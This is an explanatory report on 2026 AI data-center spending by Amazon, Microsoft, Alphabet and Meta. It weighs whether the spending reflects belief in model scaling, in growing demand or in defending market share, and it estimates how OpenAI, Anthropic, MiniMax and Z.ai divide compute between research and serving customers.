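# What AI data-center spending bets on: better models, more use, or market share

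## The spending and the three beliefs it could rest on

AI data centers are large buildings full of specialized chips, on which companies train artificial intelligence models and run them for customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) are among the biggest builders. The industry calls these four American companies hyperscalers because they own very large data centers. They expect combined capital expenditure, or capex, of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Capex is money spent on long-lived assets, which here are mainly chips, servers, buildings and power equipment.

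A company might build AI data centers because it expects models to keep improving as developers train them with more computing power, because it expects people to use existing models far more, or because it fears losing customers to a rival with spare capacity. Commentators often read the spending as a sign that insiders expect the first. But if larger training runs stopped producing better models, a company that built for either of the other reasons could still have reason to build.

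### How much the companies spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capex in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier and 22% from the previous quarter. The companies' own figures support that total. Alphabet reported $51.4 billion and Microsoft $45.2 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), and *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $34.9 billion for Meta. Amazon's figure depends on the method. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, and gets $78.7 billion. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (Bao, 2026) gives $75.9 billion, which would lower the four-company total to about $207 billion.

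| Company | Capex, third quarter 2026 | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
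| Total | $210.2 billion | over $630 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft had expected to spend $175 billion as late as July. It cut that by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut doesn't suggest that it wants to spend less. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), so the four-company total overstates the spending on AI alone. Amazon's budget has still grown quickly from its 2025 capex of $128 billion.

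None of the four has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, and the analyst consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is about $1.1 trillion for hyperscalers as a group. Analysts have so far underestimated spending. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, they expected capex to grow roughly 20%, and it grew more than 50% each time, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). When Goldman published that note in December 2025, the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion, about $200 billion below what the four companies now expect. Goldman also calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the late-1990s telecom investment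 boom, and they are now on course to spend more than that.

Capex leaves out what the companies have promised to pay later. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that a lease on a data center still under construction stays off the company's balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building. Until then, the future payments appear only in a footnote. Companies also sign contracts to buy chips and energy. Some of these are take-or-pay commitments, which require the buyer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it.

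Two totals for these promises cover different groups of companies. *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (All-Weather Media, 2026) reports that the credit rating agency Moody's counted about $2.8 trillion at five companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and the software and cloud company Oracle), up from $350 billion in 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion at seven companies, those five plus Nvidia and Broadcom, which supply chips to the others.

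In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the Fed's number from the seven companies' filings and reached $3.18 trillion: $1.14 trillion in leases yet to start, $1.93 trillion in purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion in guarantees for other companies. This total is a ceiling because it counts decades of payments at face value and includes guarantees that the companies will pay only if something goes wrong. It also includes $279 billion of orders placed by Nvidia, which is a supplier rather than a hyperscaler. Adding the total to annual capex would double-count some spending, since many of the purchase contracts will turn into capex as deliveries arrive.

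The companies have committed themselves years ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capex for 2026. Meta has signed leases with start dates from late 2026 through 2036.

### What they buy, and whether they can afford it

Most of the money goes on equipment that wears out or falls behind within a few years. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The remaining 35% went on data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. According to Lu (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, about 75% of Microsoft's capex for the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. A building and its power connection can therefore serve several generations of chips, but the owner has only about six years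 to earn back the cost of each one.

A company can run out of cash while reporting record profits because it spreads the cost of its servers over their useful lives, a practice known as depreciation. If a hyperscaler pays $6 billion for servers that it expects to use for six years, it spends the cash at once but deducts only $1 billion a year from its profit.

In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI projected that hyperscalers' capex would soon exceed their operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates before any investment. The projection used cash capex at the same five companies that Moody's examined. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, their capex grew by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI presented this as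 a simple extrapolation rather than a full forecast, and adjusting for the seasons moved the date back by about a quarter.

The companies' combined capex very probably overtook their operating cash flow on schedule. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald also gives a rolling twelve-month total for those three and Microsoft, which fell from $150.6 billion at the end of June to $62.4 billion at the end of September. That drop means the four companies' free cash flow was $88 billion lower in the new quarter than in the quarter it replaced, the third quarter of 2025. Their free cash flow had averaged about $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025. Unless the replaced quarter was far above that average, their combined capex exceeded their operating cash flow by tens of billions of dollars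 in the new quarter. Including Oracle would lower the figure further, since its capex already exceeded its operating cash flow in June.

Amazon accounts for much of the swing. Its free cash flow over twelve months was minus $7.6 billion at the end of June, according to Amazon (2026), and minus $42.4 billion three months later, the company reported. Alphabet (minus $9.1 billion for the quarter) and Meta (minus $2.1 billion) also went negative sooner than Epoch AI had projected, which was the first and third quarters of 2027, respectively. But a European Commission fine and stocking up on chip systems that it sells to others reduced Alphabet's cash flow. Meta's capex includes principal payments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Epoch AI leaves those payments out, and Meta's shortfall is small enough that excluding them could erase it.

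This does not mean the companies are in distress. Amazon's operating income in the same quarter was $28.1 billion, with its highest margin ever. But the companies now depend partly on outside money. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by issuing shares and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*. A company that builds with borrowed money has more to lose if its reasons for building are wrong.

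### From a chip purchase to a customer's payment

Several of the best-known AI developers, the companies or divisions that train leading models, do not own most of the data centers they use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent much of their compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Any part of that bill that is rent is an operating cost for Anthropic and revenue for the owners of the chips, who have already recorded the chips as capex. Adding the developers' bills to the hyperscalers' capex would therefore count the same machines twice.

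A hyperscaler buys chips from a supplier such as Nvidia, records the spending as capex, installs the chips in a building with power and cooling, and rents them out. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares prices for such rentals with the cost of construction, which Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had put at about $50 billion per gigawatt. (The industry measures big sites by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The five-year contracts pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year per megawatt, a thousandth of a gigawatt. At Huang's figure, each dollar of construction brings in 19 to 37 cents a year, or between 97 cents and $1.87 over the whole contract, before running costs and interest.

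Contracts of three to six months pay about $40 million a year per megawatt, or 80 cents on the dollar. The owner can take a high price that may not last or a much lower one that the tenant has promised to pay for years. These prices are only a rough guide to what a hyperscaler charges a developer, because the landlords include specialist builders such as IREN and CoreWeave, and Microsoft is the tenant in one of the deals.

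The developer uses part of the rented compute to build its next models and part to serve customers, who pay by subscription or by the amount of text they process. Some customers buy access through a cloud company instead of directly from the developer. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies through a service named Bedrock.

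A young AI developer can pay for computing power with investors' money long before revenue from customers covers the cost, and sometimes the investor is also the company supplying the computing power. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns a stake in it, and in the second quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, primarily from its Anthropic investments. A developer's payments to its supplier are therefore weaker evidence of final demand than payments from the people and businesses that use the models. Meta trains its own models and earned $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion third-quarter revenue from advertising. Most of the return on its chips has to come from advertising unless it finds new products to sell.

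### How developers use the compute

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of building a model. The model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Post-training is everything done afterward to make the model more capable and usable. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grading system scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

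A developer runs many experiments before the final training run, which produces the model it releases. These include small trial runs, tests of new methods, and the generation of artificial training data, and the public never sees most of them. Research compute covers all of this work, including the final run. A company could therefore need much more research compute even if its final runs stopped growing.

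Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A chatbot uses it for every reply, and an AI agent uses it for every step it takes while writing software. Developers also need inference for research, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of attempts, which are then scored. Developers differ in how they divide compute between research and customers, and this division is separate from how much compute they rent.

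### The three beliefs

The scaling belief is that putting more compute into developing models will keep making them more valuable. The extra compute might go into larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning or experiments. In Meta's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg comes close to stating this belief when he describes the company's goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone". That goal makes little sense for someone who expects models to stay about as good as they are.

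The demand belief is that paid use of models will grow enough to fill the new capacity. Better models would help but aren't strictly necessary, since businesses could take years to make full use of existing ones. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." She was describing customers waiting for capacity, and her statement would be just as true if the next generation of models were disappointing.

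The share belief is that a company needs capacity to keep its customers and win others from competing clouds and platforms. A customer that Microsoft cannot serve may go to Amazon, and may then move its databases and other software there. On this view, a company could reasonably build more than it expects to fill if it thinks losing customers would cost more than leaving some chips idle. The hyperscalers might all reason this way and together build too much capacity.

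The three claims are compatible, but any of them could be false while the others hold. An executive can make more than one of them in a single call. In October Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made a claim about demand when he predicted that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Bao reports that he also argued that Amazon has to invest to keep its leading position, which is a claim about share. Jassy expects six to eight models of comparable quality to coexist within two or three years, with most businesses using several of them. Amazon could sell access to all of them through Bedrock, so its plans need not depend on any one developer's training runs succeeding.

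## What each belief predicts, and why spending alone cannot tell them apart

The three beliefs would lead a company to build differently, even if it spent the same amount. Larger training runs need different sites from a service that answers customers' questions, and a failed run matters far more to a company that was counting on better models. The table shows what an observer should expect if only one belief drove a company's spending.

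| What to look at | Scaling belief | Demand belief | Share belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of compute used for research | High, even while paying customers wait | Falls as paid use grows | Low, with some capacity held ready for new customers |
| Size and networking of sites | Very large sites with fast links between chips | Many sites, close to customers or cheap power | Sites wherever rivals are selling |
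| Type of chip | Chips that can train large models | More and more chips designed for inference | Whatever chips customers ask for |
| Timing of purchases | Before any customer has signed | As contracts start | Ahead of contracts, to have capacity ready |
| Response to cheaper inference | Moves the spare chips to research | Builds more only if use grows faster than costs fall | Matches rivals' prices and keeps building |
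| Response to a disappointing training run | Cuts plans for larger runs, at least if failures repeat | Little change while existing models sell | Little change unless a rival's run succeeds |
| Response to a rival's expansion | Speeds up if being first to a better model pays | Builds the same or less, since the rival may take some customers | Builds more |

### How far to trust the signs

The research share can mislead, even though it looks like the easiest test. A developer has to order compute a year or two ahead, before it knows how much its customers will want. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that "you decide the amount of compute first", and that demand then determines how much of it goes to customers. In his toy example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion,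 and half for training, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers want less than the developer expected, the spare chips go to research. The research share then rises and the profit shrinks, even though the developer is no more optimistic about training than before.

A company gives stronger evidence of what it believes when it keeps compute for research while paying customers wait. Microsoft has faced that choice. On its October 2025 earnings call, Amy Hood said the company had to balance cloud customers against its own applications, its own research and the replacement of old servers (Microsoft, 2025). Three months later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts, "We don't want to maximize just one business of ours," as CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings* reports. Holding back capacity for research fits the scaling belief, but holding it back for Microsoft's own applications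 fits the demand belief just as well, so an outsider would need to know how much went to each.

A site's design is mainly evidence of how much a company is betting on pretraining. A pretraining run divides one calculation among many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it favors one huge site or several with very fast links between them. Answering a customer's question, which is called inference, takes far fewer chips, and a company can do it from many places. Reinforcement learning falls in between because much of it is inference. A company could therefore believe strongly in scaling through reinforcement learning and experiments without building a record-sized site.

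Chips are an even weaker sign. *To Defer or To Shift?* (2026), a study of how data centers connect to the power grid, describes training and inference as fundamentally different in hardware, power use and tolerance for delay. Yet *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) attributes the scale of the building boom to companies running both on identical hardware. Both accounts can be right, since companies may buy chips that can do either job even if the ideal equipment for each differs. Even a chip designed for inference can serve research. Microsoft planned to use its Maia 200 first for inference and for generating synthetic training data, according to Converge Digest.

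The timing of chip purchases helps more to tell the beliefs apart than the timing of construction. Hood told analysts that Microsoft generally matches short-lived assets to the length of its contracts, and that the equipment "doesn't come into play until the contracts start happening", as the demand belief predicts. But Microsoft expects to use its buildings for 15 to 20 years and has to start them well before the chips arrive, as any company would under any of the three beliefs. It also matters who the customer is. If an AI developer signs a contract because it wants to train larger models, the data-center owner is responding to demand, but that demand comes from the developer's bet on scaling.

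Cheaper inference can raise or lower the total compute customers need, depending on how strongly they respond to price. Suppose a new technique halves the compute needed for each answer, and the price also halves. If customers buy exactly twice as many answers, which economists call a price elasticity of one, total compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 1.2, customers would buy 2.3 times as many answers and need about 15% more compute, while at 0.8 they would need about 13% less.

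*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the short-run elasticity at just above one and concludes that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. The estimate is preliminary, and businesses may need years to find new uses for a cheaper service. Still, it suggests that price cuts alone won't quickly fill new data centers, so the demand belief also depends on growth from new users and new uses.

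The demand and share beliefs should differ most clearly in how they predict a company will respond to a rival's expansion. A company building only to serve expected customers has a reason to build less, because the rival may serve some of them, while a company defending its position has a reason to build more. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* gives defense as a possible motive for the cloud companies and suggests that overbuilding may be rational for those that can survive large write-offs. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) also calls their capex partly defensive, but warns that defensive spending can destroy value if the new capacity earns too little.

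Even here the reading is uncertain, since a company may take a rival's expansion as a sign of strong orders and build more to meet the demand it now expects. Executives' explanations also often fit several beliefs. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting." Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) connected his remarks to Meta's wish to lead the AI race, but someone with any of the three beliefs could have said the same thing.

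### How the option to switch hides the motive

When a company can move data-center capacity between training, inference and outside customers at little cost, it is much harder to work out why the company bought it.

Suppose a site costs 100. It returns 180 if larger training runs pay off, and 90 if they don't and the owner switches it to inference. The returns are in today's money, and the owner cares only about the average outcome. If the chance that training pays off is *p*, buying the site is worthwhile when

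180*p* + 90(1 − *p*) > 100.

The left side simplifies to 90 + 90*p*, so the owner should buy once *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. If the owner couldn't switch the site and it returned nothing after a failure, the condition would be 180*p* > 100, so *p* would have to be greater than 5/9, or about 56%.

An outsider sees a company spend 100 in both cases. If the site can only be used for training, the purchase is good evidence that the company thinks training is more likely than not to pay off. If the site is fungible, the company might buy it even if it thinks the odds are almost eight to one against training paying off. Fungible spending is therefore weaker evidence of a belief in scaling than its size suggests. The company may still hold that belief strongly, since a company certain of success would buy the same site.

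The threshold for any such site is its cost minus the fallback return, divided by the successful return minus the fallback return. The threshold approaches zero as the fallback return approaches the cost, so with a fallback return of 100 or more, a company could build the site without believing in scaling at all. A landlord can come close to this with a take-or-pay contract, because the tenant owes rent however its training runs turn out. The landlord's main risk is then that a tenant with disappointing models might be unable to pay.

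Zuckerberg described a similar plan in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He argued for building early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases" about when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will arrive. If it takes longer, Meta would use the spare compute to improve its advertising and recommendations of posts and videos. It could also sell compute to outsiders, who he said were asking almost every week. In the worst case, Meta would slow its building, accept some losses and depreciation, and grow into what it had built. This plan can make sense even if Zuckerberg doesn't think the optimistic cases are likely, but it requires a good fallback, which for Meta depends largely on advertising.

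Microsoft also makes a point of flexibility. Nadella described its "fungible fleet" as covering everything from pretraining to inference, and also databases and streaming. He contrasted this with building one enormous data center in one region, although Microsoft had recently announced a Wisconsin site that would grow to two gigawatts. A very large site is consistent with a flexible fleet if the owner can find other uses for it. (Whether owners really do switch their sites is a question for data on chip use.)

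*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) showed that a company is more willing to invest if it can withdraw later, but usually less willing to invest now if it can expand later. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) compares the ability to withdraw to a put option, a right to sell, and the ability to wait to a call option, a right to buy. A fungible site gives its owner something like a put option. The simple example leaves out waiting, because it assumes that the company must build now or never.

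Suppose instead that the company can wait to learn whether larger runs pay off, but a late site returns only 150 because rivals have moved first. The company would then build only after good news, for a profit of 50, so waiting is worth 50*p* on average. Building the switchable site now is worth 90*p* − 10, which is better only if *p* is greater than 1/4. For a site with no other use, the threshold rises from 5/9 to 10/13, or about 77%. Building early is therefore stronger evidence that the company believes in scaling when it could easily have waited.

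Data-center companies often can't count on being able to build later. Dixit and Pindyck note that shortages of land or permits make it harder for a company to expand in the future. Microsoft has met a similar limit. Hood said that for several years it had been short of space and power for its chips, rather than of chips. A company that fears missing out on a power connection has a reason to build early under any of the three beliefs.

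Kim and Kung (2017), in *The Asset Redeployability Channel*, found that when major economic and political events increased uncertainty, companies whose assets were harder to put to other uses cut investment more. If the same holds for data centers, doubts about training should reduce construction less than they would if the sites had no other use.

Low spending is no easier to interpret, because a company can hold a strong scaling belief and still spend less than one with a weaker belief and a safer source of income. Amodei told Patel that he had a hunch AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, yet Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as that forecast seemed to justify. He was much less sure how quickly the revenue would follow. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion, annualized, at the start of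 2026. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if the company ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and earned only $800 billion, Amodei said, it would go bankrupt. Patel objected that the extra compute would be valuable if a competitor was buying it. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

### Why a rise in capex barely changes the odds

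Bayes' rule measures how much a piece of evidence should change an observer's mind. The observer multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The inputs in this example are invented. An observer starts by giving the scaling and demand beliefs each a 40% chance of being the main reason for a company's spending, and the share belief a 20% chance. The observer then learns either that the company's capex has risen sharply or that the company has not changed its building plans after a disappointing training run.

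| Main reason for spending | Starting probability | Chance of a sharp rise in capex | Probability after the rise | Chance of unchanged plans after a bad run | Probability after unchanged plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling belief | 40% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 17% |
| Demand belief | 40% | 85% | 39% | 70% | 58% |
| Share belief | 20% | 85% | 20% | 60% | 25% |

The rise in capex, however large, barely changes the probability of each belief, because all three predicted it almost equally well. The unchanged plans cut the probability of the scaling belief by more than half, because a company building mainly for larger training runs would probably have reconsidered them.

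This better test is also weaker when capacity can be switched from training to inference. The table uses a 20% chance that a company counting on larger training runs would keep building after a bad one. If it could use the new sites for inference, it might well keep building. Raising that chance to 50% means the same news leaves the probability of the scaling belief at 33% instead of 17%.

Looking at more companies doesn't necessarily help distinguish the beliefs. If four hyperscalers raise their capex in the same quarter after watching one another, the increases count as fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. Even four independent increases would be little help in identifying the motive if each belief predicted them equally well.

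### How the beliefs reinforce one another

The calculation assumes that each company has one main reason to build. In practice, each belief gives a company more reason to act on the others. Better models attract customers, whose payments help fund the next model, and a company needs capacity to serve the customers it wins. Amodei argued that a developer that put all its compute into training would have no revenue and couldn't raise money for more compute, while one that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers. Zuckerberg reported that people use Meta's AI assistant more as the model behind it improves.

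Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly customers leave older models. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to models from many developers. For versions that were among the most capable when they launched, the typical share of the marketplace's revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none of it. A developer in such a market has to keep improving its models to keep its customers, which links the scaling belief to the share belief.

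The market was growing so fast that a leading version still on sale a year later typically earned only 8% less. The price of inference at a given level of quality also fell by about 70% a year, mainly because new models arrived rather than because developers cut the prices of old ones. Some of the price falls that could support the demand belief therefore come from progress in training.

OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so these figures probably overstate how quickly a large business with a negotiated contract would leave. The rate of decline also varies by use. A leading version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but didn't decline in translation. Someone who expects most growth to come from uses like translation can hold the demand belief without expecting much from the next training run. The two beliefs are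 much harder to separate for programming, which makes up half of the marketplace's classified use.

This link also changes the switching example, which assumed that a site would return 90 from inference even if larger runs failed. If customers come mainly for better models, a failure would slow the growth of demand just as owners were switching their sites to inference. Dixit and Pindyck describe the same problem with a steel plant: its owner will want to sell when the steel market is weak, but nobody will pay much for the plant then. If the site returned 60 from inference instead of 90, the company would need a one-in-three chance of success to justify building, rather than one in nine.

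The size of this effect depends on how many developers fail. If one developer's run disappoints while its rivals' runs succeed, a landlord can rent the chips to the rivals and may lose very little. If larger runs stop paying off for everyone, the landlord has no successful rivals to rent to. Existing models would then keep their customers for longer, because Zhang and colleagues find that a version loses share in proportion to how fast its rivals improve. But a stable market share would fill the new data centers only if the market kept growing.

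## How AI developers divide computing between research and customers

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent almost three times as much on computing for research as on serving customers. Anthropic's division appears to have been similar in the first half of 2026, according to its first public accounts. But final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, and part of what a developer records as research is running models for its own staff, just as it does for customers. High research spending is therefore weak evidence of a bet on ever larger training runs.

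### OpenAI's bill for 2024

Epoch AI based its estimate on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was only the 2024 share of the research cost, which OpenAI was amortizing, or spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added the training compute to get $5 billion for research in the broad sense, because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between training and research.

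The guess of two years makes little difference to the result. Under that guess, research accounts for 74% of OpenAI's compute spending. A three-year period would raise the share to 77%, and counting only the original $1 billion would lower it to 69%.

Microsoft's role matters more because it runs OpenAI's models inside its own products, such as its Copilot assistant, and the $1.8 billion presumably excludes the cost of doing so. Epoch AI thinks this extra inference was significant but may have been smaller than OpenAI's own. If the two were equal, research took 58% of the spending on developing and running OpenAI's models.

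OpenAI showed investors the documents in September 2024, so the figures for the last months of the year are projections. Epoch AI checked the figures against other reports. OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion and its large loss are consistent with a compute bill of roughly $6 billion.

To estimate how much of the research money went on finished models, Epoch AI priced the final training run of each model that OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. That window is shifted a quarter later because models come out some months after their training. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It assumed that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. A run near the middle of those ranges, with 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour, would cost $374 million.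 For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of calculations in each run and what it would cost to rent that much computing.

OpenAI's final training runs cost a total of roughly $500 million, about 10% of its spending on research compute and 7% of its total spending on compute. Halving the cost of every final run would have saved less than 4% of that total spending.

### OpenAI since 2024

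According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies that the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, are consistent with this. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors give total costs of $34 billion and calculate that OpenAI paid about half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The match is approximate because OpenAI could have paid Microsoft for other things and bought compute elsewhere.

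Neither total separates spending on research from spending on customers. An even split in 2025 would have put about $8.5 billion toward each. OpenAI's spending on customers would then have grown almost fivefold in a year, while its revenue grew about three and a half times, to $13.07 billion. Spending could have grown faster than revenue because free ChatGPT users add to the cost of inference without paying a subscription.

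Research spending could also grow quickly while shrinking as a share of the computing budget. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on computing in 2026 and divides it evenly between research and customers, research will get $25 billion, five times as much as in 2024. At the 2024 split, it would get about $37 billion. A falling research share would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI had lost confidence in research.

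### How much of research goes on final runs

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in case OpenAI was unusual. Both companies disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the size of the final training runs.

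Denain and Wu converted the calculations in each run into dollars:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's top speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The top speed is in calculations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilization is the fraction of the top speed that the chip reaches, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A run of 10²⁴ calculations costs about $2.2 million at 25% utilization and $5.6 million at 10%, if each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ calculations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

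Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. These shares are similar even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on research compute as either of the other two.

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the research total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. The reinforcement learning estimates are also weak. Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and lower utilization makes the same run more expensive. Z.ai's research total covers only computing services it bought from other companies, so if it also did research on its own machines, the true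 share of final runs could be lower than 12.3%.

Denain and Wu also considered whether companies that trail the leaders can run fewer experiments. A follower can read published research or train its model on a leader's answers, which lets it spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit as well, because the share it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu had estimates for only three companies, with wide error ranges, so they drew no firm conclusion about the cause.

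These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because developers keep their chips busy during a final run, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs took 10% of the money and did twice as many calculations per dollar as other research, they would account for 18% of the calculations.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

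Anthropic is a better test than OpenAI because it has published accounts. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

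Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have served customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the customer share at 27%, assuming that Anthropic's entire $2.4 billion cost of revenue (what it spent to deliver the services it sold) was compute. That would leave about $6.5 billion of the compute bill for everything else.

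Anthropic's total research and development expense, including salaries and shares given to staff, was probably $9.7 billion. Kahn reports that amount as spending on computing and infrastructure for research and development, which can't be right because it is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives first-half revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so total costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for cost of revenue and $9.7 billion for research and development leaves $4.9 billion for sales, marketing and administration, which is plausible for a company of that size. If nearly all of the remaining $6.5 billion of compute went to research, compute made up about two thirds of the research and development expense.

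For 2025, Epoch AI had to rely on reports in The Information, a technology news outlet. According to those reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and had revenue of $4.5 billion with a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative, but the filing suggests that their total of $6.8 billion was close. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives a compute expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Revenue in the last quarter was $2.04 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue was 0.69 times compute expense. That implies almost $3 billion of compute for the quarter and $7.3 billion for the year.

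The table collects the estimates. The shares for final training runs cover slightly different periods from the spending figures, and research in the 2026 Anthropic row includes all compute outside cost of revenue.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Research share | Final runs as a share of research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
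| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | No estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About $6.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | About 73% | No estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

Z.ai has the highest research share, but it had only $27 million of revenue in the half-year. A young developer has to build a model before it can sell one, so its research share will be high whatever its managers believe about scaling.

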